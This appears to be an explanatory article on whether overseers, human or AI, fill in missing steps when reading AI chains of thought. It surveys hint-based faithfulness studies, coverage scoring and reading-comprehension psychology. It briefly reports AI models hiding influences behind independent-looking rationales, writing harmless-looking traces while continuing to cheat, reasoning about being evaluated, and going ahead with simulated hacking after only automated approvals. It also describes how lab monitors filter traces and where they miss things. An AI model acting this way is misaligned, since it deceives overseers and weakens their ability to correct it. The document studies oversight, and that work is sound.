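# Do human overseers fill in missing reasoning when reading AI chains of thought?

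## Chains of thought and the people who check them

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that an AI language model writes before it answers. In it, the model restates the problem, works through some steps, and often returns to earlier ones. Developers first valued traces because writing out the steps makes models better at mathematics and other hard problems. Traces have since become a safety tool too, because a person can read a trace written in ordinary English and look for mistakes or bad intent.

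That only works if the reader judges what is on the page. A reader who meets an argument with a missing step may supply the step without effort. Overseers, who may be people or AI models standing in for them, read traces to judge a model's answer or conduct. They might fill in a trace's missing steps in the same way, and believe that the model had given a full justification when it had given only part of one.

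### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far, including its own output, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. A reasoning model works the same way, but its developer has also trained it to write at length before it replies, using reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the GPT-6 Astra model in September, describes models learning through this training to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

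*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical trace states that the perimeter is the sum of the sides and that one side is unknown. It then applies the Pythagorean theorem, adding 25 and 144 to get 169 and taking the square root to get 13, and sums the three sides to get 30 cm. Because the model computes each token from the text before it, the 169 is available when it computes the square root. The trace works like scratch paper in this respect, but the written steps may not play the role a reader assumes they do.

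A chain of thought is scratch work, and laboratories have a reason not to train models to polish it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarizes the argument that a trace is worth monitoring because training has shaped it to be useful for reaching the answer, not to look a particular way. When researchers penalized bad reasoning in the trace, models kept cheating and wrote harmless-looking traces. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's traces. But the same restraint means that nobody has trained the model to write out a complete argument for its readers.

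Traces are also getting terser. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more unclear phrases, though some would make sense to a reader with the right context. In its own tests, OpenAI found that Astra's traces were shorter than the previous model's and that more of them were empty or nearly empty.

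### Raw traces and summaries

Most people who use a commercial model never see its original chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw trace, which is the tokens the model generated, from a processed trace, which a provider has summarized, filtered or compressed. The explanation that a product shows its users is even further removed from the raw trace.

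AI companies differ in how much of a model's chain of thought they show. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI systems in use, OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries, as a deliberate safety measure. Google displays the full thinking process in its developer console but sends outside software only a cryptographically signed token. Accounts of Anthropic's practice differ. *Beyond Training* lists a mode that returns the raw chain of thought, but according to a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarization has been on by default since Claude Opus 4. The purpose stated there is commercial and security-related, because raw reasoning would help a rival train a copy.

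Li and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that an overseer needs to gauge how confident the model was. They also warn that summarizing may add coherence that the original lacked, but they didn't measure either risk. AISI had planned to monitor Astra's summaries, but found up to 80% of them missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

Summaries also make gaps harder to study, because when a step is missing, the reader can't tell whether the model skipped it or the summarizer cut it. A reader who mentally fills in the step could be right about the raw trace but wrong about the summary.

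### Who reads traces in 2026

Other AI models do most of the checking of chains of thought, at least on a first pass. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites an analysis in which one researcher says that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without more AI. So the laboratories have built systems in which AI models screen the activity and pass a small share of it to a few people.

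Inside OpenAI, an automated monitor covers all of Astra's tool use, including its chains of thought, and pages staff who can stop the work. The company runs a similar system on customers' traffic. That monitor checks the agent's chain of thought, its actions and the conversation for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions, and it can pause a conversation that looks dangerous. In some products, the user then decides whether to resume, based on an explanation and a record of the agent's actions. This is much less information than the monitor had.

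Anthropic uses a similar filtering process. According to the security blogger, a monitor model reviews every reasoning response from the common agent tools used inside the company, 5% of another group of reasoning responses, and between 0.02% and 25% of other kinds of internal traffic. A second stage removes false alarms, and about 50 trajectories (full records of a model's run) reach human researchers each week. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending this after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

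If the AI monitor fills in a missing justification and passes the trace as innocent, no person gets the chance to notice the gap. The term "overseer" therefore has to cover AI readers as well as human ones.

Outside evaluators read traces more slowly and with particular questions in mind. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. It found that the model's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, so it declined to treat the low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence of good character. Such a count includes only what the model writes down, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model's reasoning about being graded is "not always verbalized".

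AISI used the trace to learn what Astra had considered before it misbehaved. In simulated hacking exercises, the model sometimes asked the user for permission, received only automated messages, and went ahead anyway. In some of those cases, the raw trace showed that the model had recognized the messages as automated, which nobody could have learned from its actions alone.

People also read traces to check an answer or a grader. When Astra's results on one OpenAI test looked odd, OpenAI reviewed the trajectories by hand and found that most of the apparent misses came from flaws in the test. In some of these cases, the model had relied on an approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see.

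Professionals also read chains of thought when deciding whether to rely on a model's output. A medical system might estimate the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and write out a rationale for the doctor. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. The figure was 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems. These last two samples are small, but they suggest that the practice is most common in some of the fields where a wrong reading does the most harm.

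### Faithful, plausible, monitorable

All these readers want to know whether they can trust the trace, and that question runs together at least three properties.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require that the steps be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that together they disclose everything relevant that drove the conclusion. They test dependence by changing an assertion to its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that assertion. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that faithfulness can't be measured directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning.

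Plausibility, the degree to which a trace convinces a reader whether or not it is faithful, depends heavily on who is reading. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, according to a model's analysis of a computer program, null characters hidden inside a piece of text would make the program set aside too little memory, leaving an exploitable flaw. Three AI judges had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and all three accepted the analysis. Human experts correctly rejected it. The functions that measure the text and those that copy it stop at the same null character, so the memory is sufficient.

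Monitorability is how useful a trace is to an overseer trying to catch misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Li and colleagues make the idea testable by requiring that a monitor beat a simple baseline on cases it hasn't seen before. On that definition, monitorability depends on both the trace and the reader. Emmons and colleagues score traces for a human reader on legibility and coverage, which is how much of the needed reasoning the text contains.

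OpenAI's tests of Astra include a case where the traces were plausible but neither faithful nor easy to monitor. The tests use a method from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in which testers make one controlled change to a task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. On a set of health questions labeled "Patient Opinion", the change shifted Astra's answers, but the traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". They were unfaithful because they had an omitted influence, meaning something that changed the answer but went unmentioned. A monitor that read only the traces did worse than it had with the previous model.

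Oddly, when the monitor saw only the final answers, it did better with Astra than with the previous model, because Astra's answers more often cited the added material. On these questions, an overseer could sometimes have found an influence in the answer that was missing from the reasoning.

### What counts as filling a gap

A gap is a point where the trace lacks something needed to get from its stated steps to its conclusion, or to account for the answer. Gap-filling here means that a reader supplies the missing step and treats it as if the model had written it. The question is whether overseers do this when they read AI reasoning and, if so, when it leads them to a wrong judgment.

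If we delete the two lines of arithmetic from the triangle example, the trace goes straight from the Pythagorean theorem to "5 + 12 + 13 = 30".

An overseer who fills the gap works out the 13 almost without trying, and would later tell a colleague that the trace calculated the third side. An overseer who doesn't notice the gap reads from the theorem to the sum without calculating anything, and would have to go back and look if a colleague asked where the 13 came from. A careful reviewer might stop at the 13, do the arithmetic, find it correct, and write down that the trace left out the calculation. This is knowing repair, and it is good reviewing because the reviewer adds a step without misreporting the text. Another overseer might remember that this model is reliable at geometry, glance at the 30 and move on. That overseer is trusting the model, and has no gap to fill because they never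 followed the argument.

All four overseers approve the answer, and it is correct, so you can't tell from their approval which of these things happened. You can't tell from a feeling of having understood either, since any of them might report one. To tell the cases apart, someone has to ask what each overseer believes is in the text and whether they can produce the missing step.

The distinction hardly matters for the triangle, since any competent reader would supply the same 13, but it matters a great deal in a judgment that OpenAI's monitors make routinely. The company tracks what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model behaves well in a test because it has reasoned about who might be watching. A trace might contain a remark that the task could be an evaluation and, many lines later, a decision to leave a forbidden server alone, with nothing in the text connecting the two. An overseer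 who supplies "so I had better behave" will conclude that the model gamed its test, while one who supplies "but that makes no difference" will conclude that the model is well behaved. Either overseer could sincerely report having read the reason in the trace. OpenAI acknowledges that such a verdict is not causal and rests on interpreting the chain of thought.

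## What can be missing from a chain of thought

A shop sells pens at 4 dollars for three and gives members 25 percent off. Ana, who is a member, buys twelve. How much does she pay? A complete trace might read:

> Twelve pens are four packs of three. Four packs cost 16 dollars. Ana is a member, so she gets 25 percent off. She pays 12 dollars.

Chains of thought that reach the same answer can have any of four kinds of gap. A chain may skip a step that any reader could supply, rely on a fact that nobody has provided, leave out something that influenced the model, or omit work that the model did inside its network. Whether an overseer is justified in filling the gap depends on which kind it is, and the text alone often doesn't show which.

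### A step anyone could supply

Suppose the trace lacks the sentence about the 16 dollars:

> Twelve pens are four packs of three. Ana is a member, so she gets 25 percent off. She pays 12 dollars.

Argument theorists use the term "enthymeme" for an argument that leaves a part unstated. Grennan (1994) discusses a textbook example in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*: "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal". Readers supply "all men are mortal" from common knowledge. Readers of the pens trace have to supply even less, because the prices in the problem already determine the missing number.

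This gap is recoverable, and an overseer who fills it has checked the answer properly. The overseer is mistaken only if they believe that the model wrote the step or did it correctly. A model that mispriced the packs at 15 dollars and then subtracted 3 would also have arrived at 12, and an overseer who did the sum correctly in their head would not notice the model's errors.

### A fact nobody provided

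Now suppose the problem doesn't mention whether Ana is a member, and the trace reads:

> Twelve pens are four packs of three. Four packs cost 16 dollars. Taking off 25 percent leaves 12 dollars.

The arithmetic is correct, but the discount applies only to members, and nothing in the problem or the trace shows that Ana is a member. On the information given, the shop should charge her 16 dollars. This gap is unrecoverable, so an overseer who assumes she is a member invents a fact and approves a wrong answer.

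The mistake is easy to make because word problems rarely mention a discount that doesn't apply. It also reflects a respectable habit of charitable reading. *Enthymemes* (Paglieri and Woods, 2010) describes a widely held view that whatever a reader restores to an incomplete argument should improve it in some way, as "Ana is a member" does. Paglieri and Woods play down this kind of charity and put more weight on parsimony. Charity is an especially poor rule for overseers, because they are supposed to find out whether the argument is any good.

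Grennan doubts that such additions are missing premises. He thinks they support a claim the argument already makes, that if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. On this view, the step from 16 to 12 in the pens example already commits the model to the discount, and a reader who supplies Ana's membership is adding support for that step on the model's behalf.

### An influence the trace leaves out

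Suppose the problem again says that Ana is a member, and the prompt includes a new line: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 12 dollars." Without this line, the model forgets the discount and answers 16, but with it, the model answers 12 and writes the complete trace from the start of this section, word for word, with no mention of the professor.

The trace gives a complete argument for 12 dollars, but it leaves out the professor, whose help made the difference to the model's answer. No step looks incomplete, so the overseer can't fill in the omission and assumes that the model answered 12 because of the steps it wrote. The overseer is right about the price of the pens but wrong about why the model gave it, and would expect the model to handle the next discount correctly without a professor's help.

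### Work the model never wrote down

In the trace that leaves out the 16 dollars, the overseer filled the gap by pricing four packs at 16 dollars and taking a quarter off. But the model could have discounted a single pack to 3 dollars and multiplied by four, which is also correct. If it did, it never calculated the overseer's 16 dollars. An overseer can therefore fill a gap well enough to check the answer without being able to tell from the trace what the model did.

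Barez and colleagues give an example of a chain of thought that omits a step. A model is asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. It correctly gives the product as 6 and wrongly gives the sum as 23, but then compares 6 with 5 and reaches the right answer. The 5 does not appear in the earlier steps, so the model must have got it some other way. A reader who assumes the 23 is a typo will probably not ask where the 5 came from.

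Usually the text doesn't reveal that something is missing, so researchers have to alter the trace or examine the model's internal activity. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt one step at a time and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer drops. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, reports that Ye and colleagues found the text has less and less effect on the answer beyond 70 to 85% of the way through a trace. Young also cites Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal activity and found that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing. In those cases, the later steps may be sound even though they didn't affect the answer.

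### Gaps that mathematicians accept

A gap in a chain of thought is not necessarily a fault, so models may not need to write out every step. Mathematicians skip steps all the time, even though no other field has such strict standards of argument.

Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* considers a rule under which a proof has a gap wherever its author hasn't written out a formal derivation, in which every step follows from explicit logical rules. Under that rule, most proofs that mathematicians regard as complete would have gaps. Under a looser rule, a proof would have a gap only where no formal derivation is possible. Someone could then "prove" the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger, by writing down the axioms and then the theorem, because a formal derivation exists. Mathematicians use a standard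 between these two, which depends on what a reader can reasonably reconstruct.

In 2003, the philosopher Don Fallis sorted gaps in proofs into three kinds, whose definitions Hamami quotes. In an enthymematic gap, the mathematician has a full sequence of steps in mind but doesn't state all of it. In an untraversed gap, the mathematician hasn't tried to verify directly that every step follows. In an inferential gap, the sequence the mathematician has in mind isn't a proof. Similarly, the pens trace isn't an argument for 12 dollars if Ana may not be a member.

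Hamami counts a gap as enthymematic only when the author knows the missing steps and has checked that they work, and other mathematicians can easily rebuild them from shared knowledge. Leaving such steps out makes the new ideas easier to see.

An overseer can test whether a missing step is easy to rebuild by rebuilding it, but they can't tell from the trace whether the model worked the step out without stating it or never did it. So not every gap is a fault, but mathematicians' tolerance for skipped steps only partly applies to AI traces. A skipped step is acceptable if the overseer only wants to know whether the answer is right, because they can do the step themselves, but it leaves out information they need if they want to know how the model reached the answer.

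Mathematicians also extend this tolerance to some authors more than others. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) asked nine mathematicians to evaluate six arguments that supposedly came from either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. The sample is small, but an overseer who knows that a model is very good at mathematics could easily give its traces the benefit of the doubt they would give a colleague's work.

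### How often traces leave out an influence

Omitted influences are the best measured of the four gaps because experimenters can introduce an influence themselves. They usually compare a model's answers with and without a hint, select the cases where it switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. In their tests, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

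How often a model acknowledges a hint depends a good deal on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Young's own experiment is much larger. It covers 12 models with publicly available weights, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases with a text hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer, and found that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not reliably higher for larger models.

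These rates also depend heavily on how the traces are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied a looser method to the same traces. A program searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counted any match as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three AI models voted on the rest. The overall acknowledgment rate under this method was 82.6%.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the looser method |
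|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In 883 of 2,034 cases with the professor hint, the looser method counted the trace as acknowledging the hint and Claude didn't. The reverse happened twice. Almost all of these traces mention the professor, so the disagreement is about whether they present the professor's opinion as a reason. In the pens example, the trace might mention that a professor favors 12 dollars and then go through the packs and the discount as usual. The reader has to decide whether the professor's opinion was a reason for the answer or an aside. A method that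 counts every mention as an acknowledgment always assumes it was a reason.

The choice of judge changes which models rank highest. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the looser method and seventh with Claude as judge. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the Anthropic study, scored 74.8% with Claude as judge and 94.8% with the looser method. Young attributes the gap between 39% and 74.8% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and different judging criteria. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore close to meaningless.

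Readers who see only the answer miss more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched traces and answers separately for words related to the hint, in a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases. The words appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its traces but never in an answer. The words appeared in the answer alone in only 48 cases, so these older models very rarely showed an influence in the answer but not in the reasoning, as Astra sometimes did on health questions.

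However, the word lists are crude. They include everyday words like "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a trace that never acknowledges the hint, and they miss paraphrases.

### When nothing looks wrong

Overseers should worry most about traces that leave out an influence on the answer but still make a good argument for it. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie looked for such traces in *Correct but Incomplete*. They gave six small models questions in science, arithmetic and general knowledge, and included the right answer in the prompt as a guess by the user. For each model, they took 30 cases where the guess turned a wrong answer into a right one, and one of the researchers read all 180 traces.

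Depending on the model, 90 to 100% of the traces didn't attribute anything to the guess, and 36 to 59% of those still reached the answer by logically valid steps. Across all the models, 173 traces left out this decisive hint, and 87 of them were logically valid. So in about half of the omissions, a careful reader checking the logic would have found nothing to object to.

Richards and colleagues don't claim that this happens at the same rate in ordinary use. Their sample contains only cases where a planted answer changed the model's answer, one person judged them, and the models are far weaker than today's best. All the hint experiments are similarly restricted, because they measure how often a trace omits an influence that the experimenter planted and knows to have mattered. Nobody has a comparable figure for ordinary prompts, because nobody has a list of their influences to check the trace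 against.

### Does an unmentioned hint make a trace unfaithful?

Most of these studies call a trace unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model computes many things in parallel, and any written account has to leave most of them out. A trace could therefore omit the hint and still be accurate in what it includes.

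Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The hint test labeled at least 80% of the traces unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those traces, including one that makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the traces that this test could handle contained a step that affected the answer.

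Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question many times and measured how often at least one of several traces mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's rate rose from a low level for a single trace to nearly 90% for sixteen. They take the rise as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for lack of room. But the rate would rise with more traces for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of sixteen traces would do so 89% of the time. An overseer usually reads only one trace, so the relevant figure for them is the single-trace rate, which is 13% in this example.

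Their most interesting experiment tests whether a trace can carry an influence that it doesn't name. In the pens example, they give the model the original question, without the professor, together with the trace it wrote when the professor was in the prompt. If the model now leans toward the professor's answer more than it does with the trace it wrote for the original question, part of the influence must have come through the text. With the professor hint, this happened for every model on every set of questions. The result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because a trace may already state the hinted answer, and a model will tend to follow a stated answer however it got there. Still, it suggests that an omitted influence can tilt the written reasoning.

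In the version published in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava claim "only that the absence of hint words alone does not prove unfaithfulness," not that all chains of thought are faithful. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the overseer's problem, because the pens trace doesn't mention the professor, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

The alternative tests also have problems. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tried several measures on two models, one of which was already known to be more faithful. One measure was how much a model's answer changes when the trace is removed, on the assumption that removing a faithful trace should change the answer more. It separated the two models clearly, but it scored the less faithful model as more faithful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that no gold standard exists to settle such conflicts. It adds that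 asking people to judge faithfulness may be unsound, because they can't see the model's underlying reasoning either. People can judge whether a trace makes sense, but that doesn't establish whether it is faithful.

### Scoring a trace for completeness

In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues proposed a score called coverage, which measures how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the trace, regardless of what happened inside the model. An AI rater reads the trace and scores it from 0 to 4. A 4 means that someone with the user's level of expertise could follow the trace to the answer without adding any non-trivial step. A 3 means that most of the necessary steps are there, a 2 means that several important ones are missing, and a 0 means that none are present.

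In a worked example from the rater's instructions, the model has to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace that shows all the arithmetic but doesn't mention the Pythagorean theorem scores 3, and one that starts from the square root of 25 scores 2.

Emmons and colleagues scored five models on difficult tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They chose hard questions because a model may be able to answer easy ones without its trace. Average coverage ranged from 95.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rater noted that Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations. The models date from 2025, and their scores may not carry over to newer models with terser traces, such as Astra.

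Near-perfect coverage scores also don't rule out important omissions. If the professor hint produced the complete pens trace, that trace would still get full marks, because it contains everything a reader needs to reach 12 dollars. Emmons and colleagues explicitly separate coverage from faithfulness. The trace that assumes Ana's membership wouldn't get a score, since they rate only traces that end in a correct answer. This keeps a model's confusion on questions it can't solve from counting against its openness, but it also excludes many of the cases in which a missing premise did damage.

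Coverage is designed to catch the remaining kind of gap, skipped steps, but the rater can fill these in itself. A capable model can work out that four packs cost 16 dollars as easily as a person can. If it fills in that step without flagging the omission, it will give full marks to an incomplete trace. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's abilities "implicitly define what reasoning steps need to be verbalized". As raters get stronger, they will need fewer steps spelled out, so coverage scores could rise without any change in the traces.

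They did check whether the rater notices deletions. When they removed random paragraphs from good traces, or had a model find and remove an important step, average coverage fell substantially. Legibility, scored separately, often stayed high, so a trace can lose something essential and still read smoothly. The drop in coverage shows that the rater doesn't fill every gap, but an average can't show how often the rater misses a single deleted step. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, still describe it as unclear whether AI judges assess the reasoning or just the plausibility of the answer.

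Emmons and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had favored its own traces. The results were similar. Flash gave slightly lower coverage scores to the three models from other developers, by 0.5 to 1.2 points, which could be because it filled in fewer gaps. But it gave slightly higher scores to the two Gemini models, which doesn't fit that explanation. Since both raters come from the same family, they may skip over the same steps.

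## How readers supply what a text or explanation leaves out

In ordinary conversation, people constantly fill in what others leave unsaid. An AI rater does the same when it works out that four packs cost 16 dollars and then scores the trace as if it included that calculation. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1970s. Their materials, about picnics, turtles and kicked footballs, don't resemble chains of thought, but the studies show how readers infer missing information and how often they later remember it as something they read or saw.

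### Crossing a gap between two sentences

"Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car. The beer was warm." The first sentence doesn't mention beer, but the two sentences still make sense together. *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977) explains how a listener connects them.

They start by observing that a sentence usually presents some information as given, which the speaker expects the listener to know already, and some as new. In "The beer was warm," the existence of a particular beer is given and its warmth is new. The listener separates the given part from the new part, searches their memory for something that matches the given part, and then attaches the new part to whatever they found. In Horace's case the search fails, because the listener knows about picnic supplies but not about beer. The listener therefore makes a bridging inference, which is the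 assumption that the supplies included beer, and attaches the warmth to that beer.

Haviland and Clark measured how long readers take to infer a missing link between sentences, in experiments published in 1974. Sixteen people read pairs of sentences, one sentence at a time, and pressed a button when they felt they had understood. They spent an average of 835 milliseconds on "The beer was warm" when the first sentence had Horace getting beer out of the car. When he got picnic supplies instead, they spent 1,016 milliseconds, about 180 more, because they had to infer that the supplies included beer.

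The word "beer" appeared twice in the faster pairs, which could have made them easier to read. So Haviland and Clark repeated the experiment with a first sentence that mentioned beer without saying that there was any: "Horace was especially fond of beer." People still took longer to understand the second sentence, at 1,168 milliseconds compared with 1,031 when the first sentence said there was beer. A third experiment, with 27 people, used words like "again". Readers took longer to understand that Larry got drunk again this Christmas if they had read only that he went to a lot of parties last Christmas. The difference was smaller this time, at 74 milliseconds.

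A reader of a trace may have to do the same work. Suppose the pens trace reads "Twelve pens are four packs of three. Taking 25 percent off the 16 dollars leaves 12." Here "the 16 dollars" works like "the beer", and the reader has to use the price of a pack to work out where it came from. The delays in these experiments show that readers do extra work at such a point, but not that they know they are doing it. An overseer could easily overlook a pause of a fifth of a second.

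Sometimes the listener knows nothing that could support a bridging inference. When a story opens with "The old woman died", the reader has not heard of the woman before and adds her to the world of the story. Clark and Haviland call this addition. It is harmless in fiction, but it could also lead an overseer to accept an unrecoverable gap. If a trace reads "Ana's member discount brings the price down to 12 dollars" and nobody has said whether Ana is a member, the wording presents her membership as already known, so a cooperative reader accepts it and goes on to check the arithmetic.

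An experiment by Hornby, which Clark and Haviland report, suggests that people check the new information in a sentence more carefully than the given information. Participants heard a sentence, saw a picture for a twentieth of a second, and judged whether the sentence was true. If the picture showed a girl petting a cat, "It is the boy who is petting the cat" got the new information wrong, while "It is the girl who is petting the dog" got the given information wrong. Participants missed errors in the new information 39% of the time and errors in the given information 72% of the time. They didn't have time to check everything, so they had to choose what to look for. An overseer skimming a long trace also has to choose, but they can look back at the problem, whereas Hornby's participants couldn't look back at the picture.

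### Whose assumption is it?

When listeners bridge a gap, they also attribute the inferred information to the speaker. If someone says "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too," a listener gathers that the speaker thinks Democrats are honest, but doesn't have to agree. According to Clark and Haviland, the listener adds the inferred information to their model of the speaker's world, and not necessarily to their own beliefs.

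In conversation, listeners are usually right to fill in what a speaker leaves out. Speakers omit things on purpose, because spelling everything out would be tedious, and they count on listeners to infer what they meant. Clark traces these inferences to an implicit contract between speaker and listener about how they will talk to each other. But there is no such contract for a raw chain of thought, so an overseer who reads it as conversation will credit the model with thoughts it may not have had.

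There is often more than one possible bridge. Clark and Haviland give the example "Mavis liked Marvin very much. What he did was give her a diamond brooch." Marvin may have given her the brooch to make her like him, or because she already did. Clark and Haviland guess that listeners pick the most direct bridge and assume no more than they need to, but say they have no firm account of how people choose. For overseers, this matters most when a model remarks that its task could be an evaluation and later behaves well. "So I had better behave" is the more direct bridge because it gives the remark a purpose, but the model may not have reasoned that way.

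### How much do readers infer without being asked?

Readers have to infer the beer to make sense of the sentence. Psychologists have disagreed about how much readers infer when they don't need to.

In 1992, McKoon and Ratcliff proposed the minimalist hypothesis, which holds that readers automatically make only the inferences they need to connect nearby sentences and those based on information that comes to mind quickly and easily. Other inferences take special effort. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso replied in 1994 with a constructionist theory, in which readers search for meaning by trying to explain why things happen and why the text mentions them. Readers therefore routinely infer characters' goals and the causes of events, even across long stretches of text. But a constructionist wouldn't expect them to work out what kind of knife a character used, or to predict much of what happens next.

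Both theories predict that a reader will fill in the price of the four packs, because the gap lies between neighboring sentences and the arithmetic is easy. Their predictions seem to differ for the evaluation example, where many lines separate the model's remark from its decision. A minimalist would expect a casual reader not to connect the two, while a constructionist would expect the reader to look for a motive.

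McKoon and Ratcliff were describing the inferences people make automatically, when they have no particular goal, and they accepted that people with a goal infer more. Overseers have a goal, which is to explain why the model did what it did. The dispute therefore matters less for overseers than for casual readers, and on either theory we should expect overseers to connect distant parts of a trace.

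Readers also supply general principles, such as "all men are mortal". In one passage described in *Event completion* (Strickland and Keil, 2011), Dorothy pours water on a bonfire and the bonfire goes out. In another, she pours the water next to the bonfire and it goes out. Readers are quicker to confirm that water extinguishes fire after the first passage, apparently because they have just used that fact to connect its two sentences.

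### Remembering what was never there

Readers fill a gap when they infer a missing step and mistake it for part of the text. Memory experiments test for this mistake by asking people later what they read, heard or saw.

The best-known early study of how people fill in what a text leaves out is by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, from 1972. Some participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them, which implies that the fish also swam beneath the log. Later, they tended to accept a sentence saying that the fish swam beneath the log as one they had heard. Other participants heard that the turtles rested beside the log, so the fish need not have been beneath it, and they were better at telling the two sentences apart. The first group seems to have remembered the scene the sentence described and lost track of the wording.

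The turtle inference is valid, but Chan and McDermott, in *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, discuss sentences where the inference is only likely. After hearing that a flimsy shelf weakened under the weight of some books, people often remember hearing that it broke. They make this mistake even when they are shown both words and asked which one they heard. A shelf can weaken and still hold, so these people have added a fact that the sentence doesn't support, much like an overseer who decides that Ana is a member.

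In the four experiments in *The sources of children's source errors in judging causal inferences*, children in the first, second and fourth grades listened to stories whose outcome didn't fit the character's goal, which prompted them to infer a cause. The experimenters then asked whether the cause had come from the story or from the child, which is close to the question an overseer faces. Children sometimes credited the story with an inference they had made themselves. Adults may well be better at this, but the shelf experiments suggest that they sometimes make the same mistake.

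What people think they are reading about also affects what they misremember. In *Beyond the text* (2008), participants heard the same story under one of two titles, and the words they later falsely recognized depended on the title. They often reported vividly remembering these words, though they could have answered that the words just seemed familiar. In another experiment, the story was hard to understand without its title. People made these errors only if they got the title before the story, which suggests that they added the words while listening and not during the test. An overseer who already has a theory of what a model is up to is in a similar position to someone who got the title first.

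### Completing an event

People also fill gaps in what they see. In 2001, Hannigan and Reinitz showed people slides of everyday activities, some of which included an effect without its cause, such as oranges scattered over a supermarket floor. Viewers later tended to say they had seen a picture of the cause, a shopper pulling an orange from the bottom of the pile.

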